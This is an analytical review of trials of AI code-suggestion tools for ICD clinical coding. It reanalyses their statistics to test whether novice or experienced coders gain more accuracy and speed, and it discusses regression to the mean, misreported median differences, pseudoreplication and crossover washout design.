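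Seniors' unaided F1 of 0.72 is low for people with more than five years' experience, and well below the 0.82 that CliniCoCo scored by itself on the whole 100-code test set. Part of the reason may be that the coders were from Jiangsu and the records were from Hebei. Gao and colleagues note that Chinese provinces follow different guidelines, writing styles and versions of the classification. CliniCoCo had learned from Hebei records and could suggest only the 100 codes in use, whereas an unaided coder may have lost marks for codes that are normal in Jiangsu. Some of the seniors' gain may therefore come from the program's knowledge of Hebei's coding habits, and they would not need that help at their own hospital.

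### Time in the pilot

Both AI modes took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30% to 40% less than manual coding. The full mode, CliniCoCo, was slightly slower than the simplified one, which the team thinks may be because coders spent time adjusting its settings. The abstract reports that CliniCoCo reduced coding time by 40%, but if the range of 30% to 40% reflects the difference between the two modes, the simplified mode saved more time and CliniCoCo's saving was probably closer to 30%. The University of Glasgow's web page about the project, *Human AI collaborative clinical coding*, repeats the 40% figure without mentioning that the pilot had nine coders.

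The two experiments had different results for bare lists of suggested codes. In the study by You and colleagues, coders saved about 7% to 11% of their time with a bare list, and far more when they also had the evidence. In the pilot, coders with a bare list saved as much time as those with the full interface, or slightly more.

One likely reason is the length of the records. Picking out the relevant passages saves a coder little time in a record of 725 words, which takes a few minutes to read, but a great deal in one of 80,000 words. The tasks also differed in difficulty, which matters because a bare list of suggestions is quicker to use when most of them are right. CliniCoCo's suggestions came from 100 codes, while the records in the other team's test set used 2,207.

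### Do novices gain the most accuracy?

The least experienced coders had the largest accuracy gains in both experiments, which is the main support for the common summary. This agreement is weak evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in six if experience made no difference to the gain. The interns would have a one in three chance of the largest gain among three groups, and the novices a one in two chance among two.

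The gap between experience levels also differs in size between the two studies. In the study by You and colleagues, novices gained more than two and a half times as many points as intermediates, which is a clear difference if the four coders are typical. In the pilot the gap is small. Interns' precision and recall both rose by about 0.25, so their F1 probably rose by about the same amount, while seniors' F1 rose by at least 0.21. A gap of 0.04 equals about two codes in a test of 50, and a different pair of interns or seniors could easily reverse it.

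The gains also differ more between the experiments than between levels of experience. Seniors in the pilot gained over 20 points of F1, while novices in the other study gained 8.65 points of accuracy. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the tool, the records and the scoring method matter at least as much as the coder's years of experience.

The ranking can also change, with seniors gaining more than interns, when gains are expressed as a share of errors removed. Seniors in the pilot started 0.28 short of a perfect F1 and finished less than 0.07 short, so the recommender removed about three-quarters of their shortfall. Interns gained 0.25 but still finished below CliniCoCo alone. If CliniCoCo scored about 0.82 on the ten records, as it did on the whole test set, the interns started at about 0.57 or lower. Their shortfall was then at least 0.43,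 and the recommender removed at most 58% of it.

By the same calculation, novices probably removed a larger share of their errors than intermediates did in the MKE-Coder experiment. Intermediates gained only 3.35 points, so to match the novices' share, their unaided error rate would have to be at most 39% of the novices' rate. If novices got 30% of codes wrong without help, intermediates would have to get fewer than 12% wrong. You and colleagues say that intermediates were more accurate to begin with, but a lead of that size after two to five years in the job seems unlikely.

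Novices gained the most extra correct codes, which will matter to a manager deciding who should get the tool first. Seniors using CliniCoCo left the fewest errors in the pilot, which may matter more to someone responsible for the final quality of the data.

The summary's claim that novices gain most is plausible for accuracy if gains are measured in points, but the evidence comes from a handful of people. Its claim that experts gain least has almost no support. You et al. did not test experts, and the seniors tested by Gao et al. improved greatly. For the summary to be right, juniors would also have to gain more than seniors and less than interns, but the pilot's published text does not report such a gain.

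### Do novices gain the most speed?

The evidence on speed does not support the summary. In the MKE-Coder experiment, intermediates saved 37.38% of their time and novices saved 34.15%. With two coders in each band, this difference is too small to trust, but it does not favour novices. Intermediates had a clearer lead when both groups switched from MSMN to MKE-Coder, saving 33.00% compared with 26.02% for novices. This may be because experienced coders can judge a retrieved sentence more quickly.

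MKE-Coder reduced the novices' disadvantage in accuracy by 5.3 points but did not reduce their disadvantage in speed. Relative to novices' time, intermediates' time was about 5% lower with the tool than without it.

Novices could still save more minutes, because they probably take longer without AI suggestions. If a novice needs 40 minutes for a record and an intermediate needs 30, the novice saves 13.7 minutes and the intermediate 11.2. The novice saves more minutes whenever their unaided time is more than about 9% longer than the intermediate's. A hospital that pays by the hour would care about minutes, while one planning how many records each coder can handle would care about the percentage. The claim that novices gain the most speed is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies minutes or percentage.

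Gao and colleagues published average times for each mode in the CliniCoCo pilot but did not split them by experience level. All the evidence on speed and experience therefore comes from four coders at two neighbouring levels.

### Trials with newer language models

Some later trials tested newer or larger models than those in the two Chinese recommenders, but none reports accuracy or speed separately for novices and experts.

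AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT is fast, accurate for ICD-10 coding of PET/CT exams* describes a study by Ruhwedel and colleagues in which two experienced nuclear medicine physicians assigned ICD-10 codes to 100 PET/CT reports. One used ChatGPT o1 and the other used ordinary search engines. The physician with ChatGPT made 6 errors and took a median of 8 seconds per report, while the other made 18 errors and took a median of 135 seconds.

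A saving of 127 seconds per report is very large, but it is weak evidence that experts can gain a lot too. The two physicians were experts in reading scans, and a physician who looks up codes in a search engine may be closer to a novice as a coder. The study also had only one person in each condition, the same weakness as the CliniCoCo pilot, and coding scan reports is a much narrower task than coding a full hospital record.

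The Scandinavian trial by Chomutare and colleagues recorded experience but had too few participants to analyse its effect. Only four coders had less than five years' experience, one of them less than a year. On the long notes, three of the nine coders working without the tool were among these four, compared with one of the six using it. The groups swapped for the short notes, so the less experienced coders were then more common among those using the tool. If experience improves accuracy or speed, this imbalance would have made the tool look better on long notes and worse on short ones. The authors also suspect that their volunteers were highly skilled, and that some may have been in charge of coding at their hospitals.

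The Kaohsiung trial that Dai and colleagues published in April 2026 comes closest to testing a large language model on coders with different levels of experience. Ten certified coders, with an average of 12 years' experience, coded more than 10,000 discharge summaries over 13 weeks, either by hand or with one of three AI models. They were faster with all three than by hand. The team did not break down time or accuracy by experience, only satisfaction, which the coders rated 1,947 times as they worked.

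Coders with under 10 years of experience were significantly less likely to give high satisfaction ratings than those with 25 years or more, and the results for the coders in between were mixed. One would expect the opposite if novices benefited most and recognized it. However, satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit, because the coders saved the most time with one model, PubMedGPT-2, but gave the best ratings to another, BioMistral.

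The number of ratings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same ten people gave all of them. An experience band may contain only two or three coders, so one enthusiastic coder could raise its average. Experience also overlaps with age, training and certification level, which were all associated with differences in satisfaction too. Dai and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory.

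Eleven coders enrolled in the trial, but one who was close to retirement did not want to use the AI interface, withdrew early and refused to fill in the survey. The ratings from the most experienced coders therefore leave out the one veteran known to have rejected the tool, whose answers might have changed the results.

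## Differences between individual coders and between long and short notes

The two Chinese experiments grouped coders by years in the job and reported averages for each group. The 2021 study by Chen and colleagues in Taiwan gives a score and a time for every coder but not their experience. Its data can therefore show only whether weak coders gained more than strong ones, and weak coders are not always new. The Scandinavian trial of Easy-ICD adds another variable, the length of the note.

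### Eight coders in Taiwan

The Taiwanese recommender is an early one, built on BERT, a type of language model from 2018 that converts text into numbers and does not write answers. The team trained it on records from National Taiwan University Hospital. On its own, it scored an F1 of 0.715 on diagnosis codes and 0.618 on procedure codes there. The coders in the experiment worked at another hospital, Far Eastern Memorial in New Taipei City, and seven of the eight scored above 0.715 without help.

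The team drew 60 discharge notes at random and divided the coders into four pairs. Each pair first coded ten notes unaided, then coded five other notes with the program's suggested codes. A coder's unaided score is therefore an average over ten notes, and the aided score is an average over five. The table lists the coders from the lowest unaided score to the highest.

| Coder | F1 unaided | F1 with suggestions | Change in F1 | Time unaided | Time with suggestions |
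|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.652 | 0.892 | +0.240 | 5:23 | 3:53 |
| 5 | 0.766 | 0.978 | +0.212 | 6:23 | 5:18 |
| 1 | 0.801 | 0.893 | +0.092 | 7:49 | 5:11 |
| 7 | 0.815 | 0.838 | +0.023 | 5:45 | 5:25 |
| 8 | 0.848 | 0.827 | −0.021 | 5:33 | 6:43 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.950 | +0.083 | 5:02 | 7:32 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.960 | +0.060 | 8:19 | 6:01 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.951 | −0.029 | 4:57 | 6:16 |

(Times are averages per note, in minutes and seconds.)

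With suggestions, the median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, while the median time hardly changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds. Coders 5 and 6 together account for more than two-thirds of the total gain in F1, and two of the eight coders did slightly worse.

Chen and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in F1 (P < 0.05, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the suggestions made no difference). They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the eight coders' changes by size and compares the rises with the falls. An exact version of the test on the published table gives a P value of 0.64 for time, the same as in the paper, but about 0.055 for F1. An approximation meant for larger samples gives 0.04995 for F1, which may explain the published result. The evidence for an average gain in accuracy is therefore borderline, although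 six of the eight coders improved.

### Why the weakest coders seem to gain most

The coder with the lowest unaided F1 gained 0.240 with suggestions, and the coder with the highest lost 0.029. Across all eight coders, the correlation between unaided F1 and the change in F1 is −0.83, where −1 would mean that the gain fell in a straight line as the unaided score rose. Much of this correlation would appear even if the suggestions helped everyone equally, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that suggestions help weak coders most.

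Part of any test score is luck. Suppose two coders are equally good, with a true F1 of 0.83, and suggestions add 0.08 for both. In the unaided part, one gets ten hard notes and scores 0.75, while the other gets ten easy notes and scores 0.91. With suggestions, on new notes, both score about 0.91. The first coder appears to have gained 0.16 and the second nothing. This is called regression to the mean, which means that an extreme score tends to be less extreme the next time.

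The way the gain is calculated makes this worse. The gain is the aided score minus the unaided score, so bad luck that lowers the unaided score raises the gain by the same amount. Researchers who correlate the gain with the unaided score are therefore partly correlating the unaided score with its own negative.

Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, use invented data to show the size of the problem. They generated random "before" and "after" scores for 50 imaginary people, with no treatment effect and no link between the two scores. The correlation between baseline and gain was −0.67, and over many repetitions it would average −1/√2, or about −0.71. When they split the people at the median baseline score, the low scorers "improved" significantly and the high scorers "declined" significantly.

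This has misled medical researchers before. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe trials of blood pressure drugs in which patients with the highest initial pressure had the largest falls. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the pattern disappeared with a more suitable analysis.

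Sorting coders by years in the job avoids the worst of this, because luck on the day of the test cannot move anyone into a different band. Both You and colleagues and Gao and colleagues sorted their coders this way. The Taiwanese coders were sorted by their unaided scores, so luck could still affect which band they fell into.

### Testing the pattern with Oldham's method

Chance alone would produce a negative correlation, so −0.83 should be compared with that value rather than with zero. If suggestions left the spread of scores unchanged, the expected correlation would be −√((1 − r) ÷ 2), where r is the correlation between the unaided and aided scores. For the eight coders, r is 0.26, which gives −0.61. The observed correlation is stronger, but with eight people the difference could easily be chance (P is about 0.29).

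More than fifty years ago, the statistician P. D. Oldham proposed the simpler check of correlating the gain with the average of the two scores instead of with the unaided score. Good luck in the unaided score raises the average and lowers the gain, while good luck in the aided score raises both, so the two effects cancel if they are equally large. The correlation then depends on whether the scores became more or less spread out. If suggestions really help weak coders more, the aided scores should be closer together than the unaided ones.

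Both figures are calculated from the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the unaided scores (s₁ = 0.0970) and the aided scores (s₂ = 0.0574), and from r = 0.26.

- Gain against unaided score: (r × s₂ − s₁) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂) = −0.0821 ÷ 0.0990 = −0.83.
- Gain against the average of the two scores: (s₂² − s₁²) ÷ √((s₁² + s₂²)² − 4 × r² × s₁² × s₂²) = −0.00611 ÷ 0.01237 = −0.49.

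Weaker coders tended to benefit more, but with only eight people in the study, the correlation of −0.49 was not statistically significant (P ≈ 0.21).

Oldham's method also has weaknesses. Chiolero and colleagues point out that it relates the gain to the midpoint of the two scores, although the question is about the starting score. Lega and colleagues warn that it misleads if luck affects the two measurements by different amounts, and in the Taiwanese study it probably did. The aided scores came from half as many notes, which should have spread them out more, yet they were less spread out. This suggests that the bunching is partly real. But F1 cannot exceed 1, which squeezes high scores together whatever the reason for them. Coder 3, who scored 0.980 unaided, could not have gained more than 0.020.

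Lega and colleagues recommend trying a second method, by Blomqvist, which corrects for luck directly. It needs an estimate of k, the share of the spread in unaided scores that is due to luck, which Chen and colleagues do not report. In the CliniCoCo pilot, an average over ten records had a standard error of roughly 0.06, and if the Taiwanese notes were similar, k would be about 0.38. Without any correction, the gain is 0.085 smaller for each extra 0.10 of unaided F1. The corrected slope is (−0.847 + 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = −0.75, so the gain would still be 0.075 smaller. Most of the pattern remains on this estimate, but the uncertainty range around the uncorrected figure, about 0.03 to 0.14, includes the 0.038 that luck alone would produce.

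The weakest coders in Taiwan may well have gained most, but the strength of the evidence depends on the method used. A correlation of −0.83 is far too strong to take at face value.

### The same illusion in the coding times

The times in the Taiwanese table show how easily a pattern like this can arise without any real effect. The average time fell by only 21.5 seconds, with five coders faster and three slower, yet the correlation between a coder's unaided time and the change in time is −0.81. The two slowest coders, 1 and 2, each saved more than two minutes per note, while the two fastest, 3 and 4, became slower. A reader could conclude that suggestions speed up slow coders and slow down fast ones.

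Oldham's method reduces that correlation to −0.14. Chance alone would be expected to produce a correlation of −0.78, almost exactly what the table shows. If the coders were numbered by pair, which the paper does not state, coders 1 and 2 had the same ten unaided notes and coders 3 and 4 had another ten. The two coders who look slow may have shared a set of notes that took longer to code.

Chen and colleagues give two possible reasons why the suggestions saved no time. The coders were not yet used to the system, and the notes were simpler than their usual cases. The length of the lists may be a third reason, because checking 40 suggestions per note takes time even when they include most of the right answers.

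The paper's conclusion nevertheless states that the platform shortened coding from 20–40 minutes to 30 seconds per case. The 30 seconds is the time the program takes to produce its list and excludes the coder's time, which was nearly six minutes in the team's own experiment. Five of the eight coders were willing to use the system in their work. Dai and colleagues used a newer model and found the reverse of the Taiwanese result. Coding time fell and accuracy stayed the same.

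### The Easy-ICD trial

Chomutare and colleagues suspected that note length might explain why some recommenders save time and others do not. Their 2025 trial used 20 discharge notes from a Swedish gastrointestinal department, ten longer notes averaging 307 words and ten shorter notes averaging 166. They invited more than 100 coders in Norway and Sweden, of whom 17 enrolled and 15 finished, producing 300 coded notes.

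Participants worked online, in one sitting of 40 to 60 minutes. Everyone coded ten long notes first and ten short ones second. Group 1, with nine coders, coded the long notes by hand and used Easy-ICD for the short ones. Group 2, with six, used Easy-ICD for the long notes and coded the short ones by hand. The interface was the same in both conditions apart from the suggestions, and the software logged the time between clicks on "Next".

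| | Long notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (9 coders) | By hand: 270 seconds, 62% correct | With Easy-ICD: 119 seconds, 70% correct |
| Group 2 (6 coders) | With Easy-ICD: 121.5 seconds, 67% correct | By hand: 101.5 seconds, 60% correct |

(Times are medians per note.)

The difference in time was statistically significant on the long notes (P < 0.001) but not on the short notes (P = 0.25). Coders with the tool were slower on the short notes, which is easy to miss because the abstract gives the difference as 11 seconds but does not show which group was slower.

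Coders were more accurate with the tool on both sets of notes, but neither difference was significant (P = 0.50 for the long notes and 0.17 for the short ones). Across both sets, they got 92 of 150 notes right by hand and 103 of 150 with Easy-ICD, a difference of about 7 percentage points, which is close to the 8.65 points that novices gained with MKE-Coder. A trial would need about 660 independent notes in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the tool made no difference to accuracy.

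In a preprint of the trial, Chomutare and colleagues also report precision and recall. Recall is identical to accuracy in every condition, which suggests that they scored one code per note. Precision is 0.90 in three conditions and 1.00 for short notes with the tool, much higher than the accuracy of 60% to 70%. The precision figures are weighted averages over codes. If the weights follow the reference codes, as is usual, a wrong code that never appears among the reference codes does not lower them. The F1 scores, which rose from 0.71 to 0.74 on long notes and from 0.70 to 0.79 on short ones, have the same problem because they are calculated from precision.

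### Where the 46% comes from

Chomutare and colleagues report that Easy-ICD reduced the median coding time for long notes by 46%. They based this on a difference of 123 seconds (123 ÷ 270 = 46%), but the medians, 270 seconds without Easy-ICD and 121.5 seconds with it, differ by 148.5 seconds, or 55%.

The 123 seconds comes from the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two separate groups by ranking their results. Software for this test usually also reports a "median difference", which is the middle value of the differences between every possible pair of results, one from each group. With 90 notes coded by hand and 60 coded with the tool, there are 5,400 pairs.

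Suppose three notes took 100, 300 and 320 seconds to code by hand, and three took 80, 90 and 200 seconds with a tool. The difference between the medians, 300 and 90, is 210 seconds. The median of the nine pairwise differences (−100, 10, 20, 100, 120, 210, 220, 230 and 240) is 120 seconds, which is also correct but measures something different.

*Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the R Core Team's manual page for the statistics program R, describes as a common misconception the idea that the "median difference" is the difference between the two medians. *Mann-Whitney U Test*, the help page for StatsDirect, the program Chomutare and colleagues used, has an example in which the medians are 9.8 and 7.75, a difference of 2.05, but the "median difference" is 0.8.

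The median coding time fell by 55% with the tool. The 46% figure is a typical difference between pairs divided by the median of one group, so it measures neither the fall in the median nor the time a typical coder saved. The two figures would agree if the times in both groups had the same pattern, with one group shifted. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a 2025 statistics guide, notes that skewed data rarely meet this condition, and coding times are skewed because a few notes take very long. In the trial, the middle half of the times spanned 207 seconds by hand and 124.5 seconds with the tool, so the shapes clearly differed.

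The paper also reports that, across all notes, coding took an average of 242.6 seconds by hand and 147 seconds with Easy-ICD, or 39% less. This comparison favours the tool, because 60% of the notes coded by hand were long, compared with 40% of those coded with Easy-ICD.

### Why 300 notes are fewer than they look

The Mann-Whitney test assumes that every observation is independent. The 90 times for long notes coded by hand came from nine people, who each coded the same ten notes. A slow reader is slow on all ten, so a tenth measurement from that person adds much less information than a first measurement from someone new.

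*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an extreme example in which two rats are measured ten times each to test whether rats of this kind average 50 on some scale. Treating all 20 measurements as independent gives a range of 32.9 to 40.2 for the true average and a P value of 0.00000027. Treating only the two rats as independent gives a range of −46.3 to 119.4 and a P value of 0.287.

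The effect on Easy-ICD depends on the share of the variation in time that lies between coders. If that share were 30%, a standard correction would divide the number of notes by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The 90 notes coded by hand would then count as about 24 independent notes, and the 60 coded with the tool as about 16. The published range for the time difference would widen from 81 to 164 seconds to roughly 40 to 200. The difference between the groups on long notes would probably remain, but it would be much less certain than a P value below 0.001 implies.

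The same assumption affected the trial's planned size. Chomutare and colleagues aimed for about 32 observations per group in each half. That number suits a test that compares each person with themselves, but comparing two separate groups requires about 63 independent observations in each. The trial had nine people in one group and six in the other.

The trial's protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding*, planned for up to 30 coders and paired tests. The team dropped the paired tests because the notes in the two halves of each coder's work differed in length, and acknowledged that this gave up the main advantage of having each person code both with and without AI suggestions.

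### Does the benefit depend on note length?

In the Easy-ICD trial, Group 1 coded the long notes by hand and the short ones with the tool. The tool appeared to save a lot of time on long notes and none on short ones, but this could be simply because Group 1 was the slower group. The uneven split of experience between the groups is one reason to suspect that it was.

Language is another reason. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine coders in Group 1 were Norwegian, compared with one of the six in Group 2. Most Norwegian coders can read Swedish, but probably not as quickly as Swedes can. Five of the seven Norwegians and six of the eight Swedes had more than five years of experience, so the difference in language was separate from the difference in experience.

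The table uses the four medians to show how much time the tool would have saved if Group 1 had been slower than Group 2 by various amounts.

| Group 1 slower by | Time saved, long notes | Time saved, short notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | −17% (slower with the tool) |
| 25% | 44% | 6% |
| 44% | 35% | 19% |
| 61% | 28% | 27% |

If Group 1 was 61% slower than Group 2, the tool saved about the same share of time on long and short notes, and the apparent effect of length would come entirely from which coders were in each group. A gap that large between two group averages seems unlikely. The 44% row applies if unaided time is proportional to the number of words. Group 2 took 101.5 seconds by hand for a short note, so it would have needed about 188 seconds for a long one, while Group 1 took 270. Everyone did the short notes second, and practice may have made them faster, in which case the gap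 between the groups was smaller than 44%.

Note length plausibly has a moderate effect, because a longer note contains more text that the coder can skip or skim when a good suggestion is on the screen. The trial cannot show how large the effect is. A better design would have mixed long and short notes in both halves.

The "long" notes were also fairly short. The protocol set the boundary between short and long at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and nearly all the notes in the published trial would have been short by that standard. The trial's notes averaged less than half the length of the records in the CliniCoCo pilot, and a full Chinese hospital record is more than 250 times as long. The trial therefore has little bearing on searching a full record, which takes up much of a hospital coder's time.

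Note length does not easily explain the Taiwanese result either. The Taiwanese coders saved no time, even though they took a median of 5 minutes 39 seconds per note unaided, longer than the 4 minutes 30 seconds the Scandinavians spent on their long notes. By this rough measure, their task was no shorter. The number of suggestions may matter more. Easy-ICD shows five to seven codes from a single chapter, which a coder can check in a few seconds.

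### What the trial shows about practised coders

The trial was too small for an analysis by experience, but it provides some evidence about experienced coders, who made up 11 of the 15 participants. In Group 2, five of the six coders had over five years' experience. They coded 50 of the 60 long notes done with Easy-ICD, so the median of 121.5 seconds is essentially a result for experienced coders.

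Group 1's time by hand is a less clean comparison because less experienced coders coded a third of those notes. Still, every row in the table above shows a time saving of at least a quarter on long notes, which would be unlikely if experienced coders saved no time. This suggests that experts can also code noticeably faster with the tool, at least when the notes cover a narrow field and it offers a handful of good suggestions.

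Experienced coders had plenty of room to improve their accuracy, since the group coded only about 61% of notes correctly by hand. Some of the errors may reflect the Swedish reference coder's preferences or the participants' own specialties. The gain of about 7 points with AI suggestions is too uncertain to attribute to experienced coders in particular.

The volunteers were probably not typical. The team suspects they were unusually confident with new technology, and heard that other coders had not volunteered because they feared AI would take their jobs. Coders who distrust a tool may check every suggestion against the note and save less time.

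The researchers also planned in their protocol to examine how often coders adopted wrong suggestions and how this affected their work. The published paper does not report this, although the software logged whether coders accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion. Those logs could show whether the practised coders were quick because they recognized good suggestions or because they stopped checking.

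## Coding the same records twice: washout periods and order effects

In the Taiwanese study and the Easy-ICD trial, coders had one set of notes with AI suggestions and a different set without them, so the tool could have looked better than it was if the notes coded with AI were easier. You and colleagues avoided this in the MKE-Coder experiment by giving each coder the same 100 records under all three conditions. But a coder who sees a record for the second or third time may remember it and may have become better at the task.

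### Why researchers reuse records

Records vary enough in difficulty to hide a real gain. The spread of the interns' recall scores in the CliniCoCo pilot implies a standard deviation of about 0.19 between records. Two randomly drawn sets of ten such records would typically differ in average score by about 8 points by chance. With 100 records in each set, the typical difference would still be 2.6 points, most of the 3.35 points that intermediate coders gained with MKE-Coder. Using the same records in every condition removes this source of error.

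A crossover design, in which the same people work under every condition, also removes differences in ability. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* that a crossover trial can in theory match the precision of a trial with separate groups using half as many people. It usually needs even fewer, because two results from one person tend to differ less than results from two people. As a rough estimate, if scores varied as much as those of the eight Taiwanese coders, a trial would need about 56 coders in separate groups, or 22 working under both conditions, for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gain in F1.

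When coders code the same records twice, the order of the conditions matters. Coders may do better in the second round because they have had practice, or worse because they are tired, and either change is a period effect. Something from the first condition may also affect their work in the second, which is called carryover. For example, a coder who saw MKE-Coder suggest A54.1 for the woman with the gonococcal abscess, with the laboratory result beside it, may enter the code from memory when coding her record by hand three weeks later. The researchers would then credit the code to unaided work. To reduce carryover, researchers leave a gap between conditions, called a washout period.

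### The two-period model

The simplest crossover experiment has two rounds and two groups. One group codes the records unaided and then with AI suggestions, and the other does the reverse. Each group's average score is a sum of a few terms:

- B₁ and B₂ are the unaided first-round scores of the unaided-first and AI-first groups. (The second is hypothetical, since that group starts with the tool.)
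- T is the true gain from the suggestions.
- P is the period effect, such as practice.
- C₁ is the carryover from an unaided first round, and C₂ the carryover from a first round with AI.

| Group | First round | Second round | Change between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first | B₁ | B₁ + T + P + C₁ | T + P + C₁ |
| AI first | B₂ + T | B₂ + P + C₂ | P + C₂ − T |

Subtracting the first round from the second removes B₁ and B₂, so it does not matter if one group is more skilled. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes P as well and leaves the gain counted twice. The estimate is therefore half the difference:

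½ × [(T + P + C₁) − (P + C₂ − T)] = T + ½ × (C₁ − C₂)

If both first rounds leave the same carryover, it cancels out; otherwise, the estimate is wrong by half the difference. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* describes a simpler version of the model, in which only the active treatment carries over, so C₁ is zero. That suits a comparison with a placebo, but a coder can also remember a record from an unaided round.

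Li and colleagues illustrate the calculation with ten invented patients. The five who had treatment A first scored 9.6 higher on A than on B, and the five who had B first scored 7.8 higher on A. The estimated treatment effect is the average of these two figures, 8.7. Half the difference between them, 0.9, is how much scores fell in the second period regardless of treatment.

### A worked example

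Suppose coders get 70% of codes right without help, AI suggestions add 6 points, and practice adds 3 points in the second round.

| Order | First round | Second round | Apparent gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then AI | 70 | 79 | 9 |
| AI, then unaided | 76 | 73 | 3 |
| AI, then unaided, with 2 points of carryover | 76 | 75 | 1 |

If the AI raises scores by 6 points and coding the same records a second time raises them by 3, an experiment in which everyone works unaided first would show a gain of 9 points from the AI, and one in which everyone uses the AI first would show a gain of 3. If half the coders follow each order, the two groups' scores change by +9 and −3 points between rounds, and half the difference between those changes is the true gain of 6.

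Now suppose that coders who used the AI first remember some of its codes, which adds 2 points to their unaided score. Their score then falls by only 1 point between rounds, so the estimate becomes ½ × (9 + 1) = 5. Balancing the orders removes all of the practice effect but only half of the carryover, and the washout period has to remove the rest.

Carryover can also exaggerate the benefit, particularly for time. A coder may remember more of a record after reading it thoroughly without AI than after reading two sentences and accepting a suggestion. Suppose the tool really saves 10 minutes per record, and memory saves 3 minutes in the second round if the first was unaided but only 1 minute if the first used AI. The estimated time saving is then 10 + ½ × (3 − 1) = 11 minutes. The same experiment could therefore understate the gain in accuracy and overstate the gain in speed.

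The calculation also has to account for unequal group sizes. In the Easy-ICD trial, nine coders followed one order and six the other. With groups of those sizes, averaging all 15 coders' apparent gains in the example without carryover would give 6.6 points, because the practice effect would favour the tool for more of them. Averaging within each group first, then averaging the two results, gives 6.

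A two-round experiment provides little information for estimating carryover and subtracting it, because a difference between the two groups' total scores could come from either carryover or a difference in ability. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* includes simulations of how this correction affects statistical power. With a correlation of 0.5 and no actual period effect or carryover, a model with a carryover term detected the treatment effect in 14.4% of the simulated trials, compared with 46.4% for a model without one. Comparing the groups in the first period alone did as well as the model with the carryover term, at 14.8%.

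Li and colleagues also warn against testing for carryover and then using only the first period's data if the test is positive, because this biases the estimate. They cite the statistician Stephen Senn and others, who argue that researchers should use a crossover design only when they expect minimal carryover. Among 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments, 41% reported a washout and only 17% tried to deal with carryover in the analysis.

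### MKE-Coder's three conditions

The experiment by You and colleagues is harder to balance because it had three conditions. The paper lists them as MKE-Coder, MSMN and unaided coding, but does not report whether the coders followed that order or the team randomised it.

Three conditions can be run in six orders. The table shows how far each order would shift the measured gains if every round of practice added 3 points and there were no carryover.

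| Order | Gain over unaided coding | Gain over MSMN |
|---|---|---|
| MKE-Coder, MSMN, unaided | 6 too low | 3 too low |
| MKE-Coder, unaided, MSMN | 3 too low | 6 too low |
| MSMN, MKE-Coder, unaided | 3 too low | 3 too high |
| Unaided, MKE-Coder, MSMN | 3 too high | 3 too low |
| MSMN, unaided, MKE-Coder | 3 too high | 6 too high |
| Unaided, MSMN, MKE-Coder | 6 too high | 3 too high |

If the coders followed the order in the paper, using MKE-Coder first and then coding unaided, both practice and remembered suggestions would have helped the unaided round, so the true gains are probably larger than the published ones. If they coded unaided first, as researchers often do to get a "before" measurement, some of the published gain comes from practice.

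The order also affects the comparison between novices and intermediates, because novices probably improve faster with practice. Novices gained 5.3 points more than intermediates with MKE-Coder. If unaided coding came first and MKE-Coder last, practice alone could produce that gap if each round raised novices' scores by 2.65 points more than intermediates'. That would be a large difference for one round of 100 records, though not impossible for coders in their first two years. If the conditions ran in the order listed in the paper, faster learning by novices would instead have narrowed the gap, and the evidence that novices gained more from MKE-Coder would be stronger than it looks.

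With two coders at each level, the team could have used one order and its exact reverse. In the table, the errors for the first and last orders cancel, but only if both coders improve at the same steady rate. The two orders also do not balance carryover.

*Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines a design as balanced for carryover if each treatment comes immediately before every other treatment equally often. Three orders are enough to put each condition in each round once, for example MKE-Coder–MSMN–unaided, MSMN–unaided–MKE-Coder and unaided–MKE-Coder–MSMN. But in these orders MSMN directly follows MKE-Coder twice and never directly precedes it. Using all six possible orders balances the design, because each condition then directly precedes each of the others twice.

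A balanced comparison of novices and intermediates would therefore need at least six coders at each level, one for each order, or 12 in all. At half an hour per record, each coder would spend 150 hours on three rounds of 100 records. The 12 coders would need 1,800 hours in total, roughly one person's working year, which may explain why nobody has run this experiment on such long records.

Li and colleagues found that 72% of the glaucoma trials presented their results as if separate groups had received each treatment. The averages in the MKE-Coder paper have the same weakness. Reporting how each participant's results changed between conditions, and the order in which they completed them, would show how much of the gain could be due to practice.

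### How long people remember cases

Whether the three-week washout in MKE-Coder was long enough depends on how much the coders remembered of the records, and You et al. do not report asking them. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which pathologists and radiologists diagnosed the same cases more than once.

In *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015), three pathologists viewed 120 slides and later viewed a mix of 60 of those slides and 60 new ones. After two weeks they correctly remembered 26, 22 and 24 of the 60 old slides, or 40% overall. After four weeks they remembered 31%. If coders' memories were similar, a coder in the MKE-Coder experiment would have recognised roughly a third of the records after three weeks. If those records scored 6 points higher because the coder remembered the right codes, the average would rise by 2 points, as in the worked example.

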